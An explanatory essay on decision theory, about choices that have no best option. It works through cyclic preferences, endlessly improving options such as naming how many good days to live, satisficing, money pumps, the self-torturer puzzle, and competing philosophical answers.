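# Choosing when every option is beaten by another without end

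## What it means for a choice to have no best option

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, and its usual advice is to take the best option available. But some choices have no best option. In the cases that have troubled philosophers and economists most, every option is worse than another available option. This can happen in two different ways.

Suppose a viewer has one free evening and three television channels. She prefers channel A to channel B because A has better news, B to C because B has better music, and C to A because C has better sport. Whichever channel she watches, she prefers another. *We Are Optimizers*, a paper on whether settling for less than the best can be rational, takes this example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

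In the other example, from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003), God lets you live any finite time you choose. Suppose you name a whole number and then live exactly that many good days. Each extra day makes the life better, a large number is no harder to name than a small one, and "forever" is not allowed. If you name 30,000, which comes to about 82 years, 30,001 would have been better. The same is true of every number because there is no last one, so no choice is best even though the options never form a cycle.

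### Better, maximal and best

One option beats another when it is better, either because it has more value or because the chooser prefers it. "Better than" is a strict relation, meaning that no option is better than itself and no two options are each better than the other. Options can also be equally good, and "at least as good as" means either better or equally good.

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between x and y and between y and z, it also holds between x and z. "Better than" is transitive in the example of the days, since thirty days are better than twenty, twenty are better than ten, and thirty are better than ten. The viewer's preferences among the channels are not transitive. A is better than B and B is better than C, so transitivity would make A better than C, but the viewer prefers C to A.

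The channels form a *cycle*, a finite set of options arranged so that each loses to the next and the last loses to the first. Here C loses to B, B to A, and A to C. A cycle can have more than three members. Jitendranath's *Optimization and Beyond* gives the general condition for having no cycles. Whenever the first option in a chain is better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on to the end, the last must not be better than the first. Every transitive relation meets this condition, but a relation can meet it without being transitive. A viewer who liked A more than B and B more than C, but thought A and C equally good, would have no cycle and would still violate transitivity.

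The numbers of days form an *endless improving sequence*, which is an infinite list of different options, each better than the one before, with "better than" transitive throughout. The options must be different and the relation transitive to exclude cycles such as C, B, A, C, B, A and so on, where each entry is better than the one before it but the list contains only three channels.

A *maximal* option is one that no available option beats, while a *best* option is at least as good as every other available option. The economist Amartya Sen has stressed this distinction for decades, including in his lecture *Reason and Justice*. An option can be maximal without being best when the chooser cannot rank it against another. *Rationality within Reason* (Schmidtz 1992) starts with a man who must either fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family that needs him. If neither course is better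 and they are not equally good, both are maximal and neither is best. Sen advises such a chooser to take a maximal option rather than wait for a best one.

That advice doesn't help with the channels or the days, because neither choice has a maximal option. Every best option is maximal, since nothing can beat an option that is at least as good as everything else, so a choice with no maximal option has no best option either. If channel C were removed, A would be the viewer's best option. If the number of days were limited to 30,000, then 30,000 would be best. A maximal option must exist whenever there are finitely many options and no cycle among them. The channels form a cycle, and there are infinitely many numbers of days to choose from.

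*Dominance* is a stronger way of being better. One choice dominates another when it does better whatever else happens and whatever else anyone chooses. Suppose that after you name your number, God tosses a coin and adds ten days if it lands heads. Naming 31 gets you 41 days on heads and 31 on tails, while naming 30 gets you 40 on heads and 30 on tails, so 31 dominates 30. Dominance compares the two choices under the same toss, so it does not matter that 30 on heads yields more days than 31 on tails. The same applies when you make several choices together. If you named days by the sea and days in the mountains separately, 31 by the sea would beat 30 by the sea whatever you named for the mountains.

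In *God Meets Satan's Apple*, a paper about how a perfect creator could pick a world, Rubio (2017) states the natural principle that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. This principle can always be followed when there are finitely many options, because at least one remains after the dominated ones are discarded. Applied to the days, it rules out every number.

### A ceiling that no option reaches

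So far we have only ranked the options. To measure how far each falls short of a better one, we need to give them numerical values. Suppose that living n days has the value 1 − 1/2ⁿ. One day is then worth 1/2, two days 3/4, and three days 7/8. Each additional day halves the remaining distance to 1.

An upper bound on these values is any number that none of them exceeds, such as 1, 2 or 17. The *least upper bound* is the smallest such number, which here is 1. For example, 0.999 is not an upper bound, because ten days have the value 1023/1024, or about 0.99902. Every other number below 1 is also eventually exceeded, because the shortfall 1/2ⁿ becomes smaller than any gap as the number of days n grows.

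A *maximum* is a value that some option actually has and that no option exceeds. No number of days has the value 1, so these values have a least upper bound but no maximum. Whenever a maximum exists, it is also the least upper bound, which may be why people confuse the two. The confusion does no harm with finitely many options, because a maximum then always exists.

Now let n days have the value n. The values 1, 2, 3 and so on have no upper bound. On the first scale, an agent can aim for a *near-optimal* option, one that falls short of the least upper bound by no more than some small amount she chooses. Seven days are enough if she will tolerate a shortfall of one hundredth, and twenty are enough if she will tolerate only a millionth. On the second scale, no option is near-optimal, because there is no least upper bound.

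A choice can have no best option even when value is measured on a scale with a finite ceiling, which economists and philosophers call *bounded utility*. Readers of the example of the days often suspect that the problem arises only because there is no ceiling, and *The Number Choosing Game*, a forum post about a similar puzzle, answers a commenter who had suggested the same. In its game, a player names any number less than 100 and scores that number. Whether she says 99, 99.9 or 99.9999999, she could have named a higher one. If 100 were allowed, it would be the best choice, so what matters is whether some option reaches the ceiling.

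### What "choose the best" comes to

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she values it) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. She then chooses an option with the highest total. The underlying idea, as Mullen (2018) puts it, is that an agent ought to choose an option that comes out best in light of her beliefs and desires.

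The offer of days involves no uncertainty, so the total for each number is the value of living that long, and there is no highest total. Rubio defines a decision problem as a set of available options together with an ordering of them, and a rule of choice as a function that takes the problem and returns the permissible options. The rule "Do the best" returns the options at the top of the ordering, so for the offer of days it returns the empty set, which means that no choice is permissible under that rule.

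With the channels, the theory breaks down a step earlier, before the viewer can compare totals. Her preferences would require A to have a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A, and no three numbers can do that.

The two scales rank every number of days in the same order, but they can recommend different gambles. Suppose the agent must choose between one day for certain and a fair coin toss that gives her as many days as she likes on heads and none on tails. On the scale 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, the certain day is worth 1/2 and the toss is worth half of something below 1, so she should refuse the toss however many days she names. On the scale 1, 2, 3, the certain day is worth 1, and even a one-in-a-hundred chance of 101 days is worth more, at 1.01. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a Methuselah whose preferences are of the second kind. However small the chance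 of extra years, he would prefer it to a certain dollar if the number of years were large enough. They see nothing incoherent in these preferences, and only an unbounded scale can represent them, so they do not require every rational agent to have bounded utility.

Having no permissible option does not excuse anyone from choosing. Sen (1997) makes the general point in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. If you refuse to name a number, you presumably get no days, which is worse than any number you could have named. Some philosophers accept that there can be *rational dilemmas*, choices in which every available option is irrational. Others have looked for something an agent in this position may reasonably do, and their answers fall into three groups.

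### Good enough, stopping, and wanting less

*Satisficing* means choosing what is good enough instead of what is best. Byron credits the idea to the American economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon in his *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the subject. The word now covers two practices with very different justifications.

*Search satisficing* is taking the first option found that meets a set standard, because looking further would take time, effort or money, or is impossible. Schmidtz's example is a cafeteria. You want a balanced and reasonably tasty meal, so you walk along the counter and take the first one that qualifies, without looking at the rest. He also reports that the philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed desirable features in a house and resolved to buy the first house that had 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw scored 85 per cent, and he bought it. Rosenberg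 did not know whether he would find a better house if he kept looking, and finding out would have taken time.

*Genuine satisficing* is knowingly taking a good enough option when a better one is available with no extra drawback. *We Are Optimizers* isolates this kind of choice with a simplified house sale. The seller has five offers, each 20 per cent higher than the one before. He knows all of them, every buyer will keep to his word, he loses nothing by waiting, and he cares only about the price. A genuine satisficer could take the fourth offer. The philosopher Michael Slote defends such choices, and Jitendranath points out that this goes far beyond Simon. Simon was explaining how people with limited powers of reasoning in fact behave, whereas Slote claims that satisficing can be rational without qualification.

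Someone who names 30,000 days and is content with that is genuinely satisficing, because she knows every option and which are better, and so has nothing left to search for. She still has to say what "good enough" means. *Satisficing and substantive values* distinguishes being above some absolute threshold of goodness from being reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. A threshold of 30,000 days makes sense whether the values of the options approach a ceiling (1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ...) or rise without limit (1, 2, 3, ...). The second sense requires something to measure closeness from. A ceiling can serve that purpose even though no option reaches it, but values that rise without limit have no ceiling to use.

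A *stopping rule* determines, at each moment, whether to stop and take what one has or to go on. The need for one is clearest when the options come in steps, as in a story Rubio retells about St Peter. A newcomer at the gates of heaven may have a day there for each mark he makes in an endless notebook, but he must make the marks in hell. One more mark always looks worth making, so he never leaves if he keeps acting on that reasoning. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares repeating this kind of reasoning without end to having intransitive preferences. Both leave the agent open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her worse off. Search satisficing provides one stopping rule, which is to stop at the first satisfactory option. A searcher who is trying to optimise may instead stop once the prospect of finding something better no longer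 justifies looking further.

*Limited aims* change what the agent wants but not how she pursues it. Schmidtz calls this moderation and distinguishes it from satisficing: a person who will settle for nothing less than a million by the age of thirty may be a satisficer, but he is not moderate. The clearest limited aim is a *capped goal*, one that the agent can fully meet, after which nothing further counts as an improvement. Suppose a woman wants to live only long enough to see her grandchildren grown, and 30,000 days is enough. She then considers 30,000 days and every higher number equally good, so all of them are best options and she can name any one. A satisficer might name the same number but, unlike her, would grant that one more day would have been better.

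## A three-way cycle compared with a list that improves forever

The viewer with three channels and the person naming a number of days are both stuck because every option loses to another, and a single theorem covers both cases. Narrowing the options by rule or choosing by lottery helps the viewer but does little for the person naming days, while a small charge for each change of mind mainly helps the person naming days.

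### When a maximal option must exist

For any collection of options and any relation of beating among them, every non-empty set of the options has a maximal member exactly when there is no infinite sequence in which each item loses to the next. Such a sequence may repeat items, so the channels give one by cycling through C, B, A forever. The days give another, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

To prove this, suppose that such a sequence exists and gather its items into a set. Each item loses to the one after it, so the set has no maximal member. So if every non-empty set has a maximal member, no such sequence exists.

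Conversely, suppose that some non-empty set has no maximal member. Pick any option from it. Something in the set beats that option, so pick one that does. Something in the set beats that one too, and so on. The picking never has to stop, and it produces an infinite sequence in which each item loses to the next. (Strictly, this step needs an axiom of set theory, the axiom of dependent choice, because there are infinitely many picks and each depends on the one before.)

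The word "every" matters here, because a set can have a best option even when some of its subsets have none. If God added "forever" to the numbers of days and it beat them all, the enlarged set would have a best option, but the numbers on their own would still have none. Economists mostly care about the stronger property. Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, quotes the economist Mark Walker's 1977 remark that the interest generally lies in whether each of a whole family of sets has a maximal element. A consumer, for example, faces a different set of affordable goods whenever prices or her income change.

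With finitely many options, an endless losing sequence must contain a cycle. If there are ten options, for example, the first eleven items of the sequence must include some option twice, and the stretch from one appearance to the next contains a cycle. A finite set without cycles therefore has no endless losing sequence, so it must have a maximal member.

With infinitely many options, a sequence in which each option beats the last can go on without repeating. If "better than" is transitive, the result is an endless improving sequence like the days. A sequence can also go on without repeating when "better than" is not transitive. Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations*, give the example of a circle of radius 1 on which each point loses only to the point one unit clockwise along the circumference. Every point loses to another, so no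 point is maximal, but there is no cycle. The circumference is 2π, so a chain that returned to its start after n steps and k full turns would need n = 2πk. Then π would equal the fraction n/2k, which is impossible because π is irrational. After 44 steps the chain comes within 0.02 of its starting point, but it never returns to it exactly.

Unlike the list, the circle also offers no chance to skip ahead. One day loses to two days, and also to three and to a thousand, but a point on the circle loses only to the next point. In the three-way cycle, skipping two steps ahead from C leads to A, which is worse than C. Salonen and Vartiainen prove that when there are no cycles and each option loses to only finitely many others, a maximal option exists exactly when there is some starting option from which every losing sequence allows a skip. The theorem doesn't apply to the days, because each number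 of days loses to infinitely many others.

### What infinite sets need besides the absence of cycles

Two further conditions, *compactness* and *continuity*, are enough. A set of points on a line is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points. In general, a set is compact if, whenever a family of open regions covers it, finitely many of those regions also cover it. Continuity here means that an option y that beats x also beats every option close enough to x.

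Bergstrom proved in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (1975) that a continuous relation without cycles has a maximal element on any compact set, and Walker proved much the same two years later. Quartieri identifies an earlier version, for transitive relations, that the mathematician Alexander Doniphan Wallace used as a lemma in a 1945 article on fixed points.

To prove that some option is maximal, suppose that none is. For each option y, consider the region of options that y beats. Continuity makes each region open, and the regions together cover the whole set because every option loses to something. By compactness, finitely many of them, the regions of options y₁ to yₖ, already cover the set. Since y₁ to yₖ contain no cycle, at least one of them loses to none of them. But that option also lies in one of the k regions, so one of y₁ to yₖ beats it, which is a contradiction.

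The days fail the test because they have no upper end, and the numbers below 100 in the naming game fail because the set omits its end point. The circle is compact, but the preference over its points isn't continuous, since each point beats the point behind it but none of that point's neighbours. A set can also include its end point and still have no best option. Suppose a prospector may take any amount of gold dust up to and including a kilogram, but forfeits everything if he takes the full kilogram. Half a kilogram beats the full kilogram but loses to 999 grams and every amount between that and a kilogram, so continuity fails at the end point.

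The result does not require compactness. In *Characterization of the existence of maximal elements of acyclic relations*, Alcantud (2002) replaced it with a weaker condition that depends on the relation itself.

### The smallest group that beats everything else

Even when no single option beats all the others, there may be a group whose members each beat everything outside it. Suppose the viewer prefers A, B and C to a fourth channel that shows only a test card. Then A, B and C form such a group. No smaller group will do, because a group that contains A must also contain C, which A doesn't beat. Likewise, a group that contains C must contain B, and one that contains B must contain A. The same pattern arises in voting when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and voting theorists call the smallest such group the *top cycle*.

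With the days, there is no smallest group of this kind. The numbers from 30,000 upwards form a group whose members each beat everything below it. So do the numbers from 30,001 upwards, which form a smaller group, and so on. If a qualifying group contains n, it must also contain every number above n, because n beats none of them. Every qualifying group is therefore an upper tail of the list, and no number belongs to all of these tails. So a rule of picking from the smallest group gives the viewer three channels to choose from but gives the person naming days no options.

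Jitendranath defends this rule for cycles, proposing that someone caught in a top cycle treat all its members as if they were equally good and pick any of them. He cites Thomas Schwartz's *Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum* (1972) among earlier works that make the formal case for it. Part of Jitendranath's own argument rests on a principle he calls κ. If x is a permissible choice from some set, and y is permissible in a straight choice between x and y, then y is permissible when it joins the set. For example, if a student may choose economics from among the social sciences, and may choose philosophy over economics, then she may also choose philosophy when all of them are on offer.

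κ makes all three channels permissible. From B and C the viewer may choose B, and A beats B, so A is permissible from all three. The same reasoning works for C, starting from A and B, and for B, starting from A and C. On the list, κ permits 2 from the set of 1 and 2, and 3 from the set of 1, 2 and 3. This can continue for any finite number of steps, but each step adds only one option, so it never reaches the whole infinite list.

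κ is open to doubt even for cycles. Suppose we replace the test card with a channel D that shows A's programmes with a worse picture. The viewer prefers A to D. But D still has better news than B, and C still has better sport than D, so D beats B and loses to C. Since B is permissible from A, B and C, and D beats B, κ makes D permissible from all four. This seems wrong, because A is on offer and differs from D only in having a better picture.

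A stricter rule excludes D. One option *covers* another if it beats it and both beat the same other options and lose to the same other options. A covers D, because A beats D, and both beat B and lose to C. If the viewer may choose only uncovered options, she is left with A, B and C, none of which covers another. *Uncovered Sets*, a paper on collective choice, presents rules of this general kind as an alternative to adding institutions, such as a fixed voting procedure, when there is no maximal option. But on the list of days, each number covers the one before it. For example, thirty-one days beat thirty, and both beat everything lower and lose to everything higher. Every number is therefore covered, and the rule excludes them all.

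### Choosing by lottery

A viewer who can't settle on a channel might choose one at random, giving each a one-in-three chance. Compared with watching A, this is equally likely to give the same channel, a worse one (B) or a better one (C). Comparing it with B or C gives the same odds, so in this sense no single channel beats choosing at random. Rock, Paper, Scissors has the same structure. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a puzzle column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, says that the equilibrium for this game is to choose each option with equal probability.

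The even odds work only if the three preferences are equally strong. Suppose the viewer prefers A to B by one unit and B to C by one unit, but C to A by two. Against the even lottery, C now gains two units a third of the time and loses one unit a third of the time, so it comes out ahead. Changing the odds to a quarter for A, a half for B and a quarter for C fixes this. C then gains two units a quarter of the time and loses one unit half the time, which averages zero, and A and B also average zero. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, any finite set of options compared in this way has a lottery that no option beats on average.

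The lottery gives the viewer only a modest benefit. No channel beats it, but whichever channel it picks still loses to another. If the die picks A, for example, she would prefer C. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a lottery protects a player from an opponent who might guess her move, but the viewer has no opponent.

On an endless list even that is impossible. The statistician Abraham Wald studied a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011) sets the payoffs at 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 for a tie. It reports Wald's proof that if the players use ordinary lotteries, the game has no value, meaning no average payoff that each player can hold the other to. Suppose a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and names the number of tosses. The chance that she names more than 10 is 1/1024,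 so a rival who names 11 wins with probability 1,023/1,024. Whatever lottery she uses, there is some number she will almost never exceed, and a rival can name the next one. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* notes that finite games don't have this limitation.

Someone naming a number of days has no rival and might judge lotteries by the average number of days instead. If each day counts equally, some lotteries beat every number. Suppose she tosses a coin until it lands heads and names 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one day to the average (half of 2, a quarter of 4, an eighth of 8), so the average is infinite. But a lottery with one more day in each prize dominates this one, and a lottery with two more dominates that, so the lotteries also improve without end.

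Choosing from a list that improves forever can have an equilibrium if one relaxes the rules of probability. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Milchtaich's *Best-Response Equilibrium* requires this only for finitely many events at a time. A randomly chosen number can then exceed 1 with certainty, exceed 2 with certainty, and so on for every number. Ordinary probability forbids this, because each number would have probability zero and the zeros would have to add up to one. Milchtaich proves that under the weaker rule every single-player game has an equilibrium, including the game in which the player receives whatever number she chooses.

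But this doesn't help someone who has to give God an answer. Milchtaich interprets such a lottery as a possibly incomplete description of a choice, not a recipe for making one at random. In Wald's game, the description doesn't determine who wins. If both players choose this way, then whatever number one of them names, the other's is certain to be larger, so whichever player's number we start from, the other player wins.

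### Paying for each swap

Suppose the viewer holds a ticket for channel C, and a dealer offers to swap it for a ticket for B if she pays one cent. She prefers B to C by more than a cent, so she accepts. She pays another cent to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C, which leaves her with her original ticket and three cents poorer. With ten dollars she can go round 333 times and have one cent left. She never gets a reason to stop, because the same three gains recur on every round, and if each was worth a cent on the first round, it is worth a cent on the last. Jitendranath quotes this standard money pump from the psychologist Amos Tversky.

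Charging the same price on an endless list gives a different result. Suppose the options are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, following the earlier scale, and the chooser starts with nothing and pays one cent for each step up. The fifth step takes her from 93.75 cents to 96.875, a gain of just over three cents. The sixth gains her about 1.56 cents and the seventh about 0.78, less than the one-cent price.

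| Steps taken | Value of the option (cents) | Total paid (cents) | Left over (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 93.75 | 4 | 89.75 |
| 5 | 96.88 | 5 | 91.88 |
| 6 | 98.44 | 6 | 92.44 |
| 7 | 99.22 | 7 | 92.22 |
| 8 | 99.61 | 8 | 91.61 |

At one cent per step she should stop at six, and at a tenth of a cent she should stop at nine. Any fixed price, however small, creates a best stopping place on this list, because no option is worth more than a dollar and the total paid eventually exceeds that. At one cent per step, she would lose money by going past the hundredth step, so only finitely many options are worth comparing. If the dealer instead charges half of each gain, every step remains worth taking. A fixed price can also fail to create a stopping place when the options' values have no upper limit. If n days are worth n dollars and each day costs a cent, every step leaves her 99 cents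 better off.

Many philosophers take the money pump as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational. One reply is that the viewer can use foresight. Suppose she knows that the dealer will make three offers in turn: B for her C, then A for her B, then C for her A. She can see that if she accepts A, she will later pay to swap it for C, and she prefers B to C. So she accepts only the first offer and pays one cent to have B instead of C. Jitendranath notes, however, that other versions of the pump work even on people with foresight. Another reply is that she can adopt a plan and stick to it, whatever she is offered next.

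Jitendranath's own reply is that a person may be open to exploitation and still be rational. His example is an agent who prefers x to y but is indifferent between y and z and between x and z. Both x and z are best options for her because nothing beats either, yet she can lose money by choosing among such options. The trades he describes take her from y to x, which she prefers, so she hasn't obviously lost anything. A different order of trades does produce a clear loss. Starting with x, she accepts a quarter of a dollar to switch to z and another quarter to switch to y, then pays a dollar to get x back, which leaves her where she started but fifty cents poorer.

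If taking a best option is always rational, being exploitable doesn't prove that an agent is irrational. Defenders of money-pump arguments can answer that the fault lies in this agent's indifferences, which also violate transitivity. The example will therefore mainly persuade people who already tolerate such violations. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* presents a stronger challenge. It describes money pumps against agents whose preferences are transitive, and concludes that money-pump arguments are invalid if no other solution to those cases works.

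### The self-torturer

The channels and the days are easy to tell apart, but some cycles look like an improving list when you compare only neighbouring options. In the best-known example, from *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagines a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting for $10,000, and he can never turn it down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest settings are excruciating.

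At every setting the man prefers the next one, since it pays $10,000 more and feels no worse. Yet he prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1000 with ten million dollars. His 1,001 options therefore form a cycle, but he can't take the step that closes it, from 1000 back to 0. If he follows his preferences week by week, he ends up at 1000 and would gladly return the money to be rid of the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls such a case a "dynamic choice problem", in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each choice seems to serve him well. Quinn thought most of us were in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, including one more bite of food, puffs of smoking that may lead to lung cancer, and pleasant moments of idleness that add up to a wasted life.

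The rules for choosing within a cycle don't help him much. The top cycle contains every setting, so a rule that permits any member of it permits 1000. The rule about covered options doesn't exclude 1000 either, because no other setting beats and loses to exactly the same settings. A looser rule does exclude it. Under this rule, option A rules out option B if A beats B and everything that beats A also beats B. The settings that the man prefers to 1 are all moderately comfortable and well paid, and he prefers every one of them to 1000, so 1 rules out 1000. This excludes the worst setting, but he still has to find a place to stop.

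Quinn advises choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. Suppose the man plans to stop at 200, with two million dollars. When he gets there he will prefer 201, and nothing prevents him from going one step further and stopping then. Quinn held that reason serves a person's preferences, and on the usual version of that view it is irrational to pass up an available option that one prefers, all things considered. The objection, then, is that Quinn's theory of rationality doesn't support his advice.

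If this objection is sound at 200, it is just as sound at every other setting, so it leads to 1000. MacIntosh (2010), in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, accepts this result, which most people would take as a sign that something has gone wrong. He argues that if the man's preferences really are intransitive, it is rational for the man to go on to the maximum, and that no move makes him worse off than he was before it. The second claim is true of each move taken alone. But when the man began, he could have ended up at either 0 or 1000, and he has ended up at the one he likes less. MacIntosh's conclusion follows only if the man should ignore that comparison because he can no longer act on it.

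Whether he should ignore it depends on whether a choice within a series is the same as that choice on its own. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum thinks it is not. According to *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), a report on his talk in the student newspaper The Varsity, a good solution must recommend turning the dial if the man has only one turn to make, and must allow or require him to stop somewhere if he faces the whole series. Quinn's plan meets this test. With a single turn there is nothing to plan, and the man should take the money. But in the full series, the plan requires him to refuse an offer at 200 that he ought to accept if it came alone, and his reason for refusing is the other offers around it.

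One can also deny that there is a cycle of value here. If setting 1 felt exactly like 0, and 2 like 1, and so on up the dial, then 1000 would feel exactly like 0. It doesn't, so some of the steps must add pain, even if the man can't detect it by comparing neighbours. There may then be a setting at which further pain outweighs another $10,000, and that setting would be best for him even though he prefers the next one. Andreou (2019), in *Better than*, argues that even if cyclic preferences can be rational, we should go on presuming that "better than" has no cycles. Jitendranath reports a similar dispute over a series of lives that begins with two years of torture and ends with millions of years of a hangnail. Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve trace the apparent cycle in such examples to a mathematical mistake, and Erik Carlson disputes their argument.

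The man can't find his stopping point by comparing neighbouring settings, but he can compare settings that are far apart. If he considers only 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 1000, he can feel every difference, and his preferences may well be transitive. If they are, one of the eleven settings, say 200, will be best. If he had started from 50 and gone up in hundreds, he might have picked 250. Both are sensible places to stop, and neither is the only right one. Spacing out the options doesn't help the person naming days, because 100 days, 200 days, 300 days and so on also get better without end.

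## Naming how many good days you will live

The offer of days leaves out most of what makes real choices hard. You name one number, once, with no information to gather and no one to compete against. The only question is which numbers are permissible, meaning you could name them without being irrational.

Stairs (2008), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, discusses the same puzzle using a blank cheque. The reader notes that whatever amount you write, it would be irrational not to ask for more, yet cashing the cheque for even one dollar beats leaving it uncashed. Stairs first suggests that extra dollars may matter very little once you have a trillion. That is plausible for money, because people run out of things to buy, but less obvious for days, since each extra one is another good day of living.

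### Two premises that forbid every number

The trouble follows from two premises that most people would accept. The *removal* premise is that a permissible option stays permissible when some other options disappear. If you may order the soup from the full menu, you may still order it after the kitchen runs out of fish. Economists call a version of this contraction consistency. The *pair* premise is that when there are only two options and one is better, you may not take the worse one.

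Suppose you may name 30,000 when every number is on offer, and God then withdraws every number except 30,000 and 30,001. By the removal premise, you may still name 30,000. But 30,001 is better, so by the pair premise you may not. This is a contradiction, so you may not name 30,000 when every number is on offer. The same reasoning works for any number n and n + 1, so you may not name any number.

Together, the two premises rule out any option that another option beats, so they allow only maximal options. If God had capped the offer at 30,000 days, they would have allowed only 30,000. With no cap, they rule out every number. The argument doesn't depend on infinity or on "better than" being transitive, so it also rules out all three of the viewer's channels.

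We usually also assume that every choice has at least one permissible option. That assumption and the two premises cannot all be true when you choose how many good days to live. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019) describes conflict between dominance and maximising rules and other plausible principles as a common theme of puzzles with infinitely many options. The main answers reject different claims.

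| Answer | What it gives up | What you may name if only 30,000 and 30,001 are left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No number is permissible | The assumption that some option is always permissible | 30,001 |
| A good enough number is permissible if there is no best one | The removal premise | 30,001 |
| A good enough number is always permissible | The pair premise | Either |
| Numbers only rank as more or less rational | The question of which numbers are permissible | 30,001 |

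### Accepting that every number is irrational

The philosopher Roy Sorensen accepts that some choices have no permissible option. *Can God Satisfice?* (Kraay 2013) cites Sorensen's papers from 1994 and 2006 and quotes his verdict on a bottle of wine that improves every day: "reason declares there is no permissible alternative". Naming how many good days you will live has the same structure, so the same verdict should apply.

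This answer keeps both premises and doesn't have to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable numbers. But it implies that you are irrational through no fault of your own. When someone has no acceptable option, we can often trace this to an earlier mistake, such as making two promises that she can't both keep. Here you have only received a generous offer, and you would be irrational whether you accepted it or not.

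The verdict that every option is irrational is also the same for naming one day, naming a billion days and refusing to name a number. A defender can add that some irrational choices are worse than others, and that refusing is the worst of all. That seems right, but then the useful advice, to name a large number, comes from the ranking, and the verdict adds nothing to it.

### Good enough when there is no best

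Langtry (2006), in *God and Infinite Hierarchies of Creatable Worlds*, discusses almost exactly this offer and concludes that you are rationally required to satisfice. He thinks it obvious that you should name some number rather than walk away, and he argues from three conditions on a coherent decision theory:

- It should not recommend against each of several actions while also recommending that you perform one of them.
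- It should recommend against an action if it identifies a rival as more rational.
- It should recommend any action that it identifies as rationally required.

Naming some number is rationally required, so the theory must recommend that you name one. If the theory also implied that naming n + 1 is always more rational than naming n, it would recommend against every number while recommending that you name one, which the conditions rule out. Langtry concludes that for at least one sufficiently large number, naming the next number is not more rational, although the extra day would make you better off.

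Langtry therefore separates having a better life from making a better choice. He accepts that, other things being equal, someone who intentionally brings about a better outcome acts better. But he makes an exception when every option has a better one, the chosen option is good enough, and choosing nothing would be far worse. If only 30,000 and 30,001 are left, there is a best option, so the exception no longer applies and you must name 30,001. Langtry thus keeps the pair premise and gives up the removal premise.

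Giving up removal has the strange result that a more generous offer can let you settle for far less. Suppose that ten million days would be good enough when there is no limit on the number you can name. If God caps the offer at a trillion, you must name a trillion, because that is the best option. If God lifts the cap, you may name ten million again.

Langtry could reply that a requirement to take the best applies only where there is a best. But after God lifts the cap, a trillion days are still on offer, and they are as much better than ten million as they were before. It is hard to see why that difference should stop counting against choosing ten million because even larger numbers are available.

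The argument also assumes that at least one option must be rationally permissible. Langtry says explicitly that decision theory should not make a wise choice impossible here. Sorensen rejects this assumption, so the argument won't persuade him. It counts against people who agree that you should name a number but still think that a larger one is always more rational.

### The fountain of youth

Michael Slote rejects the pair premise. His example in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), as Kraay describes it, is a fountain of youth that gives off rays of life and happiness. The closer you stand, the more you get, but there is no closest position. Slote holds that some distances are rationally permissible even though you could have stood closer.

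Moral philosophers call an act *supererogatory* when it is good but goes beyond what duty requires, such as running into a burning house to save a stranger. Slote thinks rational choice has something similar. A person who stops one metre from the fountain may not be irrational, and one who stops half a metre away does more than reason requires. In Slote's terms, there is a gap between being rational and being ideally rational. No such gap could exist if it were always irrational to pass up something better, and he counts this against that assumption.

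That is a good reason only for someone who already believes in the gap. The comparison with morality also has a weak point. Saving the stranger is beyond the call of duty largely because it is dangerous, and we don't think duty demands that much. Taking another half-step towards the fountain involves no sacrifice, so we can't explain in the same way why reason should not require it.

Slote also appeals to moderation. Someone may decline a second dessert because she is satisfied as she is, and someone might name 30,000 days for the same reason. If she really wants no more than that, she has a capped goal and her choice needs no defence. It does need one if she is a genuine satisficer, who settles for 30,000 days although she would prefer more.

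*We Are Optimizers* considers an objection that Schmidtz calls the *better reasons rule*, which says that whatever makes an option superior is also a reason to choose it. Any reason to choose 30,000 days is a slightly stronger reason to choose 30,001. The paper finds this objection too quick, because the satisficer denies this link between a better option and a better reason. Its own objection is that she can't explain why she stops where she does. If she rejects 29,999 because 30,000 is more, to be consistent she should reject 30,000 for 30,001. If she doesn't appeal to size, she needs some other reason for stopping at 30,000.

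Moderation is even less help when you choose for someone else. Langtry imagines that you are a child's guardian and must name how many good days the child will live. You may be content with little for yourself, but that is no reason to give the child less.

The choice for the child also raises an objection to *satisficing consequentialism*, the view in ethics that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, argues that every version of this view permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose you have named 40,000 days for the child, and God then gives you a button that reduces the number to 30,000. If 30,000 is good enough, and a good enough option is always permissible, you may press the button for no reason. Langtry avoids this result because you then have only two options, and he requires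 you to take the better one.

### Ranking the numbers without permitting any

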